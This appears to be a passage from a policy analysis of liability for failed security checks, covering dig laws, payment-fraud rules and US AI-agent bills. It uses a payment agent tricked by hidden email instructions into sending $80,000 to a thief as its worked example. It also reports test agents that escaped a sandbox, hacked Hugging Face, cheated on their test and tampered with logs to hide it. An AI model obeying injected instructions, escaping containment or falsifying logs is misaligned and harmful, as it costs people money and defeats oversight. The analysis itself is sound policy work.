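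The federal government has since put more pressure on states to enforce their laws. It withholds certain grants from states that exempt municipalities, state agencies or their contractors from the one-call requirements. Under a 2015 rule, PHMSA can also take action directly against an excavator if the state's enforcement is inadequate.

### How much damage still happens?

In 2025 the Common Ground Alliance collected 221,717 separate reports of damage in the United States and Canada, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026). Ten causes accounted for 86 percent of incidents. The table groups the causes by the stage at which the process failed.

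| What went wrong | Main causes, with share of incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody called | No notice to the centre (22.3%) | 22.3% |
| The marks were missing or wrong | Locator missed the line (14.2%); locator marked it inaccurately (9.2%); nobody responded (4.2%) | 27.6% |
| Someone called but dug badly | Dug too close to a line after checking the marks (14.8%); didn't dig test holes to check the marks (7.2%); other poor digging (6.2%); dug outside the area on the ticket (3.0%); failed to support the ground or the line (2.7%); dug after the ticket expired (2.2%) | 36.1% |

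Failure to call was the largest single cause, but missing and inaccurate marks together caused more damage. Most of these incidents could still have happened even if every excavator had called. The share caused by failure to call fell from 26.2 percent in 2023 to 24.5 percent in 2024, the latter according to Heavy Equipment Guide. But organisations report to the Alliance voluntarily, so these percentages partly depend on who reports.

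Damage can still occur after an excavator calls. South Dakota Boards and Commissions recorded 1,828 incidents in 2021, and in 1,310 of them the excavator had a ticket. Excavators obtained 183,947 tickets that year, so there were 7.1 such incidents per 1,000 tickets, up from 3.8 in 2012. Better reporting may explain part of that increase. Nobody knows how many people dug without a ticket, so the damage rates with and without one can't be compared.

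The longer trend is harder to establish. *Groundbreaking Safety*, an article on state one-call laws, reports that major excavation damage to pipelines fell by about 30 percent between 2005 and 2016. The Common Ground Alliance estimated about 317,000 incidents of damage to buried lines of all kinds in 2015, 9 percent fewer than the year before, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Common Ground Alliance’s 2015 DIRT Report* (2016). But the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Improving Upon Our Dig Laws* (2019) criticised the method behind such estimates. The Common Ground Alliance had used data from states that seemed to report well to predict damage in the rest, based on factors such as population and construction spending.

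Progress then stalled, with reported damage steady or slightly higher between 2019 and 2021, according to Equipment World's *Contractors Still Fail to Call 811 to Prevent Utility Strikes, Report Shows*. The Common Ground Alliance now uses an index based on organisations that have reported for at least three years in a row. The Alliance groups counties by how urban and rainy they are and how many relevant companies they have, then uses a high value from each group to estimate damage in every county in that group. The index was 83.6 in 2021, 100 in 2022 (the baseline year), 94 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data* calls the 2025 figure a record high. Some of the rise probably comes from more construction, because the index measures total damage without adjusting for the amount of digging.

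The record is better for serious pipeline accidents. PHMSA counted 581 deaths and injuries from excavation damage by third parties between 1993 and 2012, or about 29 a year. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure cites federal figures of 136 deaths and injuries from excavation damage to pipelines between 2014 and 2023, or about 14 a year. The definitions may not match exactly, but a difference this large is probably real.

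### Can the laws take credit?

In a 1978 survey cited by Zebe, most participants in early one-call systems reported less damage after joining, and some reported reductions of 60 or 70 percent. These were the participants' own before-and-after comparisons, and a company that joined after an unusually bad year would probably have had less damage afterward anyway.

Zebe analyzed 363 yearly records from gas distributors in 26 states between 1980 and 1982. After allowing for construction, population, miles of pipeline and other factors, Zebe found fewer serious incidents in states with a damage prevention law. Requirements that utilities join a one-call system and answer every notice made no measurable difference.

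Duties on utilities may still help despite that second result. All the distributors in the sample already took part in a one-call system, so Zebe couldn't measure the effect of legally requiring a utility to join. The benefit of having a law is also uncertain, because states that passed one early may have taken safety more seriously in other ways. Zebe also found that a 1 percent increase in a one-call system's advertising was associated with about 0.2 percent fewer incidents, so part of the benefit may come from telling people about the service.

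In a more recent analysis cited by PHMSA, damage rates were 108 percent higher in states with five or more exemptions from the duty to call than in states with fewer. A company that had investigated more than 100,000 incidents found a similar pattern. Exemptions for property owners seemed to increase damage, especially when the state also exempted hand tools, but exemptions for farming did not. PHMSA still called the available data "incomplete, inconsistent, and inadequate". The data rarely showed whether the person who hit a line was exempt, or whether the exemption caused the accident.

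Some evidence suggests that enforcing these laws also reduces damage. When PHMSA proposed stronger federal enforcement in 2012, it examined three states that had begun enforcing their laws and found that excavation incidents had fallen by at least 63 percent in each. PHMSA warned that other factors could have contributed, and it assumed smaller effects in some of its estimates.

The years after 811 was introduced are especially hard to interpret because construction fell sharply in the recession that began in late 2007. Less building generally means less digging, so damage would probably have fallen even without 811. Better maps and detection equipment may also have helped. Together, the studies make it likely that one-call laws prevent some damage, particularly when the laws have few exemptions and someone enforces them. But the studies don't support a reliable estimate of how much, and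 none isolates the effect of 811.

### Late marks and weak enforcement

The contractor behind the New Jersey building could follow every rule and still have to postpone the work because a utility was late. In 12 states that the Common Ground Alliance examined, excavators received all their marks or clearances on time for only 30 to 70 percent of tickets in 2023, and for around 50 percent in most of those states. These figures are imperfect, partly because an excavator and a locator may agree on a later date without updating the system. A contractor with a crew and rented machinery waiting has a strong reason to start before the marks arrive, or not to call next time. The Alliance thinks late marking weakens excavators' confidence in the system, and that utilities have to mark on time more often if more excavators are to call.

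In March 2026 the locators' trade association, NULCA, criticised the one-call process in a paper described in Construction Equipment Guide's *CGA Applauds NULCA Paper on “System Designed to Fail”* (2026). NULCA blamed missing or poor maps, too many tickets, a surge in construction and the outdated design of one-call systems. Fining locators for being late won't correct inaccurate maps. The Common Ground Alliance advises utilities to stop choosing locating contractors mainly on price and to let locators correct maps in the field.

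States have been slow to address these problems in their laws. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure found few substantive improvements in state laws between 2016 and 2024. It cites PHMSA's 2017 finding that mapping technology and better information sharing could reduce excavation damage by up to two-thirds.

Some states have put more pressure on utilities. In New Mexico, excavators send a "warning" request when a utility hasn't marked its lines or responded, and the utility is then supposed to reply promptly, ideally within two hours. The state's regulator can use the centre's records to investigate. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission took over enforcement in that state in April 2018. Utilities there left 7.67 percent of notices unanswered in 2018 and 2.13 percent in 2024. A late or missing response from a utility was still the most common violation in 2024, with 555 cases.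 Reported damage fell by 5 percent that year, even though tickets rose by 3.3 percent.

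## Which other laws make the loss depend on a security check?

Thieves, unlike buried pipes, change their methods when a check starts to stop them. Laws on payments and data security have addressed this problem for decades, and several make the loss depend on whether someone carried out a check. In the United States, these laws probably don't let the property manager recover the $80,000 from its bank, because the agent used valid credentials.

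### Who pays for a fraudulent business transfer?

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has adopted, governs wire transfers and other payment orders from businesses. The bank must refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, unless it can show that it carried out an agreed check. A court works through up to four questions:

1. Did the customer authorise the payment? Under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, which follows the model wording, a payment also counts as authorised if agency law makes the customer responsible for it. The customer then bears the loss.
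2. If not, had the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, and was it "commercially reasonable"? A judge decides this by considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
3. Did the bank follow the procedure in good faith, along with any written instructions from the customer? The bank has to prove that it did.
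4. If so, can the customer prove that the thief didn't get in through the customer's own staff, systems or information? If it can, the bank bears the loss after all. The customer's carefulness is irrelevant here, according to the rule that the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri quoted in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2013).

Choice Escrow held money for people buying and selling property. A thief infected an employee's computer, took over the company's bank login and sent $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had required a password and checked that the transfer order seemed to come from a computer it recognised. It had also offered "dual control", in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Choice declined because it usually had only one employee handling transfers. It later asked the bank to block transfers abroad. The bank said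 it couldn't and suggested dual control again, but Choice declined again.

A federal district court ruled for the bank without a trial, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that ruling in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Under Article 4A, a customer that turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to use another one takes the risk. Choice's expert argued that the bank should have compared each order with the customer's usual payments by size, type and frequency. LexBlog (2014) reports that the appeals court rejected that argument. The court also let the bank seek its legal fees from Choice.

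Banks sometimes lose these cases. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), another federal appeals court found a bank's procedure unreasonable. The bank had asked its security questions on practically every payment, giving keystroke-recording malware more chances to capture the answers. Its software had also scored the thefts as unusually risky, but nobody reviewed them. Courts can therefore expect more of banks as criminals' methods improve, without waiting for lawmakers to amend Article 4A. But a bank may not learn whether its procedure was good enough until after a theft.

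### Would the bank have to repay the $80,000?

The manager didn't want to pay a thief, but the bank received a valid order from software that its customer had chosen and connected to the account. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the bank's legal position as largely settled. A customer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that follow, unless the bank knew the customer had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

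The manager could argue that it had authorised the agent to pay only genuine contractors. If a court agreed, the payment would be unauthorised, but the bank could still rely on its security procedure. The manager would then have to prove that the thief didn't gain access through the firm's systems, which would be difficult because the hidden instructions arrived in its mailbox and took effect in its software.

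The manager would have a much better claim if it had told the bank in writing to release no more than $5,000 a day and the bank had accepted that limit. The bank would have known that the agent had no authority to send $80,000, and it would have broken the customer's instructions by paying. Dual control would also have helped if a person had held the second login. If the firm had given both logins to the agent, the bank would still have received two valid approvals.

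In the United States, the recipient's bank can usually rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the number belongs to someone other than the named contractor. Banks in the United Kingdom and the euro area compare the name with the number and warn the payer if they don't match. That warning might have prevented the theft, but only if the software had shown it to a person or stopped the payment.

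### Why American consumers have more protection

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, protects consumers even if the bank followed every procedure. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise that to $500, and if the consumer ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days, there is no limit on what they can lose to later thefts. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't increase the consumer's share of the loss.

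These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. If a consumer gives someone a card or login, that person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Goodwin applies this rule to agents, even when an agent does something the consumer never intended. Oddly, this means a consumer is usually protected if a thief tricks them into revealing a password, but may not be if they give the password to an agent and the thief tricks the agent.

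The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), however, concluded after talks with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that the existing rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, found that Regulation E has no clear framework for disputes over these payments, and that neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed updating it.

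Consumers have somewhat more room to dispute credit card purchases. The outcome depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks could cover an agent that exceeded its instructions. But consumers can also dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the shop usually bears that loss. Wire transfers are largely exempt from Regulation E. Gygi (2025) argues that courts should accept the federal consumer finance regulator's view that the exemption doesn't cover every step of a wire transfer.

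### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European banks generally have to use strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. This usually means two independent proofs from different categories, which are something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint) (Freshfields, 2026). The payer also has to see the amount and the payee. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication and the payment was unauthorised, the payer normally bears none of the loss unless they were part of the fraud. Businesses can agree to less favourable terms with their banks.

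The requirement has worked best for cards. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because payments abroad are riskier in other ways. The benefit was less clear for bank transfers.

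Criminals have adapted by persuading people to approve the payments themselves. Authentication can confirm who is paying, but not whether someone is deceiving that person (Payment Expert, 2025). The Banco de España's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* shows that total fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though this was only about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments. Customers bore around 85 percent of the losses on bank transfers (Cyprus Mail, 2025). A customer who has passed the check and approved the payment usually has no right to a refund.

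Agents raise a different problem because the person may never see the payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank is authenticating the consumer or the authority the consumer gave the agent. If the manager's bookkeeper had connected the agent to the account and never looked again, nobody would have seen the $80,000 or the thief's account number before the money left. A European bank that accepted such a payment without an exemption might have to refund it if a court decided the bookkeeper's original consent didn't cover it.

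The EU is close to replacing these rules. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. A few days later, Berryman (2026) pointed out in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament still had to vote and nothing was law yet. The new regulation would make banks refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. This refund would not apply if the thief posed as a contractor. According to Mondaq, the regulation would also connect refunds to a bank's failure to monitor transactions. The Fine Print (2026) reports that companies that supply authentication technology would have to pay for direct losses, up to the value of the payment, if they failed to support strong authentication.

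### Britain's refunds for people tricked into paying

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The sending bank repays the victim, normally within five business days, and can recover half from the bank that received the money. This split also gives the receiving bank, which opened the account the criminal used, a reason to watch its own customers. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct £100, and it can refuse to pay a grossly careless customer who was not vulnerable.

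Unlike Article 4A, the scheme doesn't let a bank avoid the loss by proving that it followed a reasonable procedure. Banks choose their own checks and pay when those checks fail. They can therefore change a check as soon as criminals get around it, without asking whether the old one still satisfies the law.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), banks returned £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in eligible cases, during the scheme's first 18 months. In the first quarter of 2026 they returned £72.6 million, or 89 percent. They rejected only about 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care.

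An independent evaluation published by the Payment Systems Regulator in July 2026 estimated that the policy had reduced fraud losses by £73 million a year. It found that the banks with the worst records had improved most, and it found no evidence that customers had become reckless. The estimated net benefit, after the banks' extra costs, was £17 million to £29 million.

The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), is less positive, and reported that total APP losses rose by 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million. The latest figures, in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show another £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 percent on a year earlier. Banks returned 65 percent of that. These totals include international payments and losses at larger companies, which the scheme doesn't cover, so they don't directly contradict the evaluation. UK Finance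 also objects that the evaluation undercounts slow frauds such as romance scams, whose victims may not notice for months. The refunds clearly help victims, but the evidence that they reduce fraud is less certain.

A British property manager with the same problem might be covered by neither the scheme nor the older rules on unauthorised payments. The loss would fit under the scheme's cap if the firm was small enough, but the scheme covers customers who were deceived into paying, and here the thief deceived only the software. The older rules would generally require a refund if the payment was unauthorised, but the bank could reply that the firm had consented by connecting the agent. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees the core issue as when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it.

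### State laws that reward good data security

Some American states protect firms that had a recognised security programme before a data breach. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. It gives a firm a defence against negligence and similar claims if it can prove that it had a written programme that reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the firm's size and resources and on how sensitive its data is. When the publisher revises a framework, the firm has a year to comply with the new version, so the requirement can change as attacks change.

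Other states offer different levels of protection. Utah's 2021 law provides a similar defence, but not to a firm that knew about a threat and failed to act on it within a reasonable time. Connecticut's law of the same year protects firms only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. In 2025, Texas gave similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with easier requirements for the smallest.

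Little is known about how these defences work in court. Eight years after Ohio's law took effect, there seems to be no widely reported ruling in which a firm won by proving it had followed a framework. Most breach cases end too early for such a ruling, and a firm may hesitate to use a defence that requires it to show the other side its security records. The laws might still encourage firms to adopt a framework, or help them settle for less, but both effects are hard to measure.

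Ohio's defence would not protect the manager from the owner's claim, because stolen money isn't a data breach and the defence doesn't cover breach of contract. It might apply if the agent had emailed the tenants' Social Security numbers to a stranger. Even then, a firm could follow a general framework fairly well without testing whether its agent obeys hidden instructions.

### What banks, card networks and regulators have said about agents

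Card networks have begun to write rules for purchases by agents. In 2025 Mastercard introduced a system that gives an agent its own digital credential in place of the customer's card number. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a company from fines by the network, but customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that in April 2026 American Express became the first card network to offer purchase protection for agents.

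Some banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describes that bank's new terms. Such terms can't remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E, so they matter most for business accounts and for payments that would count as authorised anyway. Regulators are examining whether banks are treating customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

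Regulators have mostly said that existing responsibilities still apply. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned businesses that they can't abdicate responsibility when their agents go wrong. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). In July, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

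Any new rule will have to deal with a lack of evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may know what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Visa's record-keeping requirement would help with card purchases, but not with the $80,000, which left by bank transfer.

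## What do lawmakers in the United States propose on agent liability?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Members of Congress have since proposed several laws on agents, while the Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Most of the bills deal with hacking or security standards. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced before the incident, would do the most for the building's owner.

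### What happened at Hugging Face, and why it led to bills

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the attack on Hugging Face to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

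In Painter's account, the agents were trying to do well on their test, and no outsider had planted instructions in something they read. This was therefore not a prompt injection, and screening the agents' input would not have stopped them. OpenAI did limit what the agents could reach, which is the check that fits this case, but the limit failed.

It is easier to write a bill about this incident than about a diverted invoice. OpenAI had trained the models and was also running the agents, so no separate developer and deployer could blame each other, and no criminal outside the company was involved. Hugging Face had no part in the test. Prosecutors could have charged an OpenAI employee with hacking for deliberately doing the same thing, but it is much less clear that anyone committed a crime when the agents did it without being told to.

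Two days after OpenAI's disclosure of a cyber incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026). Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on consumer agents on the day of the disclosure, but he had published a draft in June, so the incident can't have been his reason for writing it.

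On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's law on access to computers. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. It isn't asking for damages, so even a complete win would not settle who pays when an agent causes a loss. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

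### The White House's case for existing law

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, argued for liability by saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party. Two other Republicans on the subcommittee, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, were more worried about falling behind China. At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

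The administration also says it wants AI companies to pay for harm, but it would rely on existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, takes a similar view. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that Trump wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but specified no penalty.

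A reasonable argument for this approach is that companies that have to pay for harm, like the banks in Britain's refund scheme, can change their precautions as attackers change their methods. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. He thought state negligence and product liability law, along with laws against unfair business practices, could apply to some harm by agents.

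But Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clearer statute. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law hasn't settled whether AI companies must stop their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is also hard to apply because it covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. The CFAA also lets some victims sue, but expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could act in ways that would be criminal for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

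Weil's warning applies most clearly to criminal law. A victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended harm, and in California a defendant can't use the AI's autonomy as a defense. The economic loss rule is a bigger problem for the building's owner. Bessent wants AI creators to be liable, but because of that rule, relying on existing law in a case like the diverted invoice mostly means relying on the deployer's liability.

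### Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

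Today's leading models are capable of hacking and their developers test them for it, so the condition about knowledge would nearly always be met. A case against a developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. As 葉 describes it, the bill doesn't name any safeguards, so courts would have the same problem they have under negligence law, except that in a criminal case the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were unreasonable. Murphy wants executives of responsible companies to face punishment, possibly including prison, which would be a severe penalty for failing to meet an unwritten standard.

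Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so. In the press release, which Targeted News Service carried, Hawley used the word "announced".

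The bill would probably not help the building's owner, because the property manager's agent paid the thief from an account the manager had allowed it to use, which isn't hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed into part of a computer system don't break the CFAA by using that access for a bad purpose. The bill could matter more if hidden instructions made an agent break into someone else's computers.

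LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested going further by letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also recommended strict liability for deaths, serious physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. Neither proposal would cover the loss of $80,000 transferred through an authorised account.

### The AI LEAD Act would treat AI as a product

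Durbin and Hawley, in the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), propose a federal product liability law for AI. Dick Durbin is a Democratic senator from Illinois. Their bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. That covers the agent vendor as well as the company that trained the model. Someone harmed by the system could win by proving any one of four things:

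- the developer was careless in designing the system;
- the developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system didn't live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective, and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way.

The last of these, strict liability, would apply even if the developer had "exercised all possible care" and had never dealt with the person harmed.

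The bill defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule wouldn't block a claim under it. This is the most important difference for the building's owner. The European Union's new product liability directive, by contrast, excludes purely financial loss.

The owner would still have to prove a defect. For a claim of careless design, the owner must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. The owner could point to a version of the agent that asks a person before it pays a new account. That change would have cost the vendor almost nothing, so the vendor would have difficulty arguing that it was unworkable.

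The developer of the underlying model could reply that nobody knows how to build a model that never obeys hidden instructions. The owner would then have to name a more resistant model or a better screen that the developer could have offered at the time. The bill's rule about alternative designs refers only to claims of carelessness, so it isn't clear whether the owner could avoid this requirement by relying on strict liability. If so, a court could find a model defective for obeying a thief even though every competing model sometimes does the same. Developers would surely fight that reading, because it would expose them to a claim after almost any successful injection.

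The bill would also let a court infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, unless something else was the sole cause. The vendor would argue that the thief was the sole cause, but the thief got the money only because the agent followed the hidden instructions.

### What the AI LEAD Act would mean for the property manager

The bill would bar developers from "unreasonably" limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, and courts would not enforce terms that did so. Suppose the manager has repaid the owner and wants the money back from the vendor, whose contract caps claims at one year's fees, or $6,000. A court that found the cap unreasonable could let the manager seek the full $80,000. The bill also covers terms that limit liability under state law, so a court could refuse to enforce the cap even if the manager brought an ordinary state claim.

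The manager would also have little liability under the bill itself. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Using the agent to pay invoices is neither, because the vendor sold it for that purpose. Even switching off an approval step might not count as a substantial modification. The definition excludes changes that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated, and a vendor that lets customers turn off approval in the settings can expect some to do so.

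A court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was also a defendant, could pay, and was subject to the court's jurisdiction. The owner could presumably still bring a separate contract claim against the manager, because the bill replaces state law only where the two conflict. But it is less certain that the owner could join that claim to the federal suit and keep it there. Many owners would sue the vendor, which probably has more money.

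This could weaken the incentive to carry out checks. The manager decides whether anyone looks at an $80,000 payment, and the vendor can't watch every customer. A deployer that expects the vendor to pay has less reason to spend a bookkeeper's time on approvals. The possibility of a claim under state law and the embarrassment of losing a client's money would limit this effect.

If the developer can't pay or is beyond the court's reach, the bill makes the deployer owe whatever the developer would have owed, even if the deployer was careful. The deployer can try to recover the money from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company usually isn't worth much. A manager that bought its agent from a small start-up would therefore be guaranteeing the start-up's product, probably without realising it.

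The bill doesn't require any particular check or prescribe steps for developers, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website. But it could help enforce checks that another law required. If a product violates a safety statute or regulation, courts must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If Congress required payment agents to ask before paying a new account, an agent without that feature would automatically be defective in a case like the owner's. The owner would still have to prove that the missing feature caused the loss. Complying with the statute would count in the vendor's favour but wouldn't fully protect the vendor from liability.

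Claimants would have four years to bring the federal claim, counted from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The claim would also cover harm that happened before the bill became law, as long as the claimant sued afterwards. Businesses dislike retroactive rules because they can't go back and add a precaution.

### Other proposals to make developers pay

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is close to strict liability. The draft could help the building's owner a great deal, because the owner is a third party. But the owner would gain little if the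 final text defined harm to exclude purely financial loss, or defined developers to include only the company that trained the model.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for "catastrophic" risks on the same day. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would likewise impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm.

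The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released in March, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Prompt injection is foreseeable, so the duty could cover it, but this would help the owner only if the duty also extended to financial loss. The draft would also override some state AI rules while letting states pass stronger protections, and the law firm doubts that it would produce the single national rulebook its supporters want.

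### Registration and security standards

Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let consumers use agents of their choice, which the bill calls "custodial user agents", to shop, post or change settings. Because platforms would have to accept agents built by outside developers, Warner added rules about who may offer one.

According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, the June draft would require companies to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An agent would have to follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also have to keep real-time records of its actions. No contract could waive these duties. The company offering the agent would have to take reasonable measures to ensure the agent complied,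 and the FTC could remove a company from the register for repeated violations.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that certification by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning the company would count as compliant unless someone proved otherwise. Some one-call laws similarly attach a legal presumption to a step taken in advance. But a certificate covers the product in general and isn't evidence that anyone checked a particular payment.

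The bill doesn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies. Davis Wright Tremaine lists prompt injection among the problems the bill leaves unresolved. The bill would require the FTC to work with banking regulators and other agencies on proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes by these agents. This recognises the problem but postpones a solution until after the bill has passed.

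If an agent followed a thief's instructions, a consumer might still sue and argue that the agent's maker was negligent per se because it broke the bill's duty of care. A court might reject that argument, as the appeals court did in the SuperValu data-breach case, because Congress gave enforcement to the FTC. The duties also protect only individual users, so they wouldn't cover the property manager, which uses its agent for business, or the building's owner, who isn't the agent's user.

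The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (Republican, New York), deals more directly with checks. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a year to write standards for deploying agents securely (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The standards would cover how to verify what agents do, test their security and keep tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep a continuous inventory of their agents.

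The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bill creates no liability. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks, a security software company that would probably gain customers if more firms had to monitor their agents.

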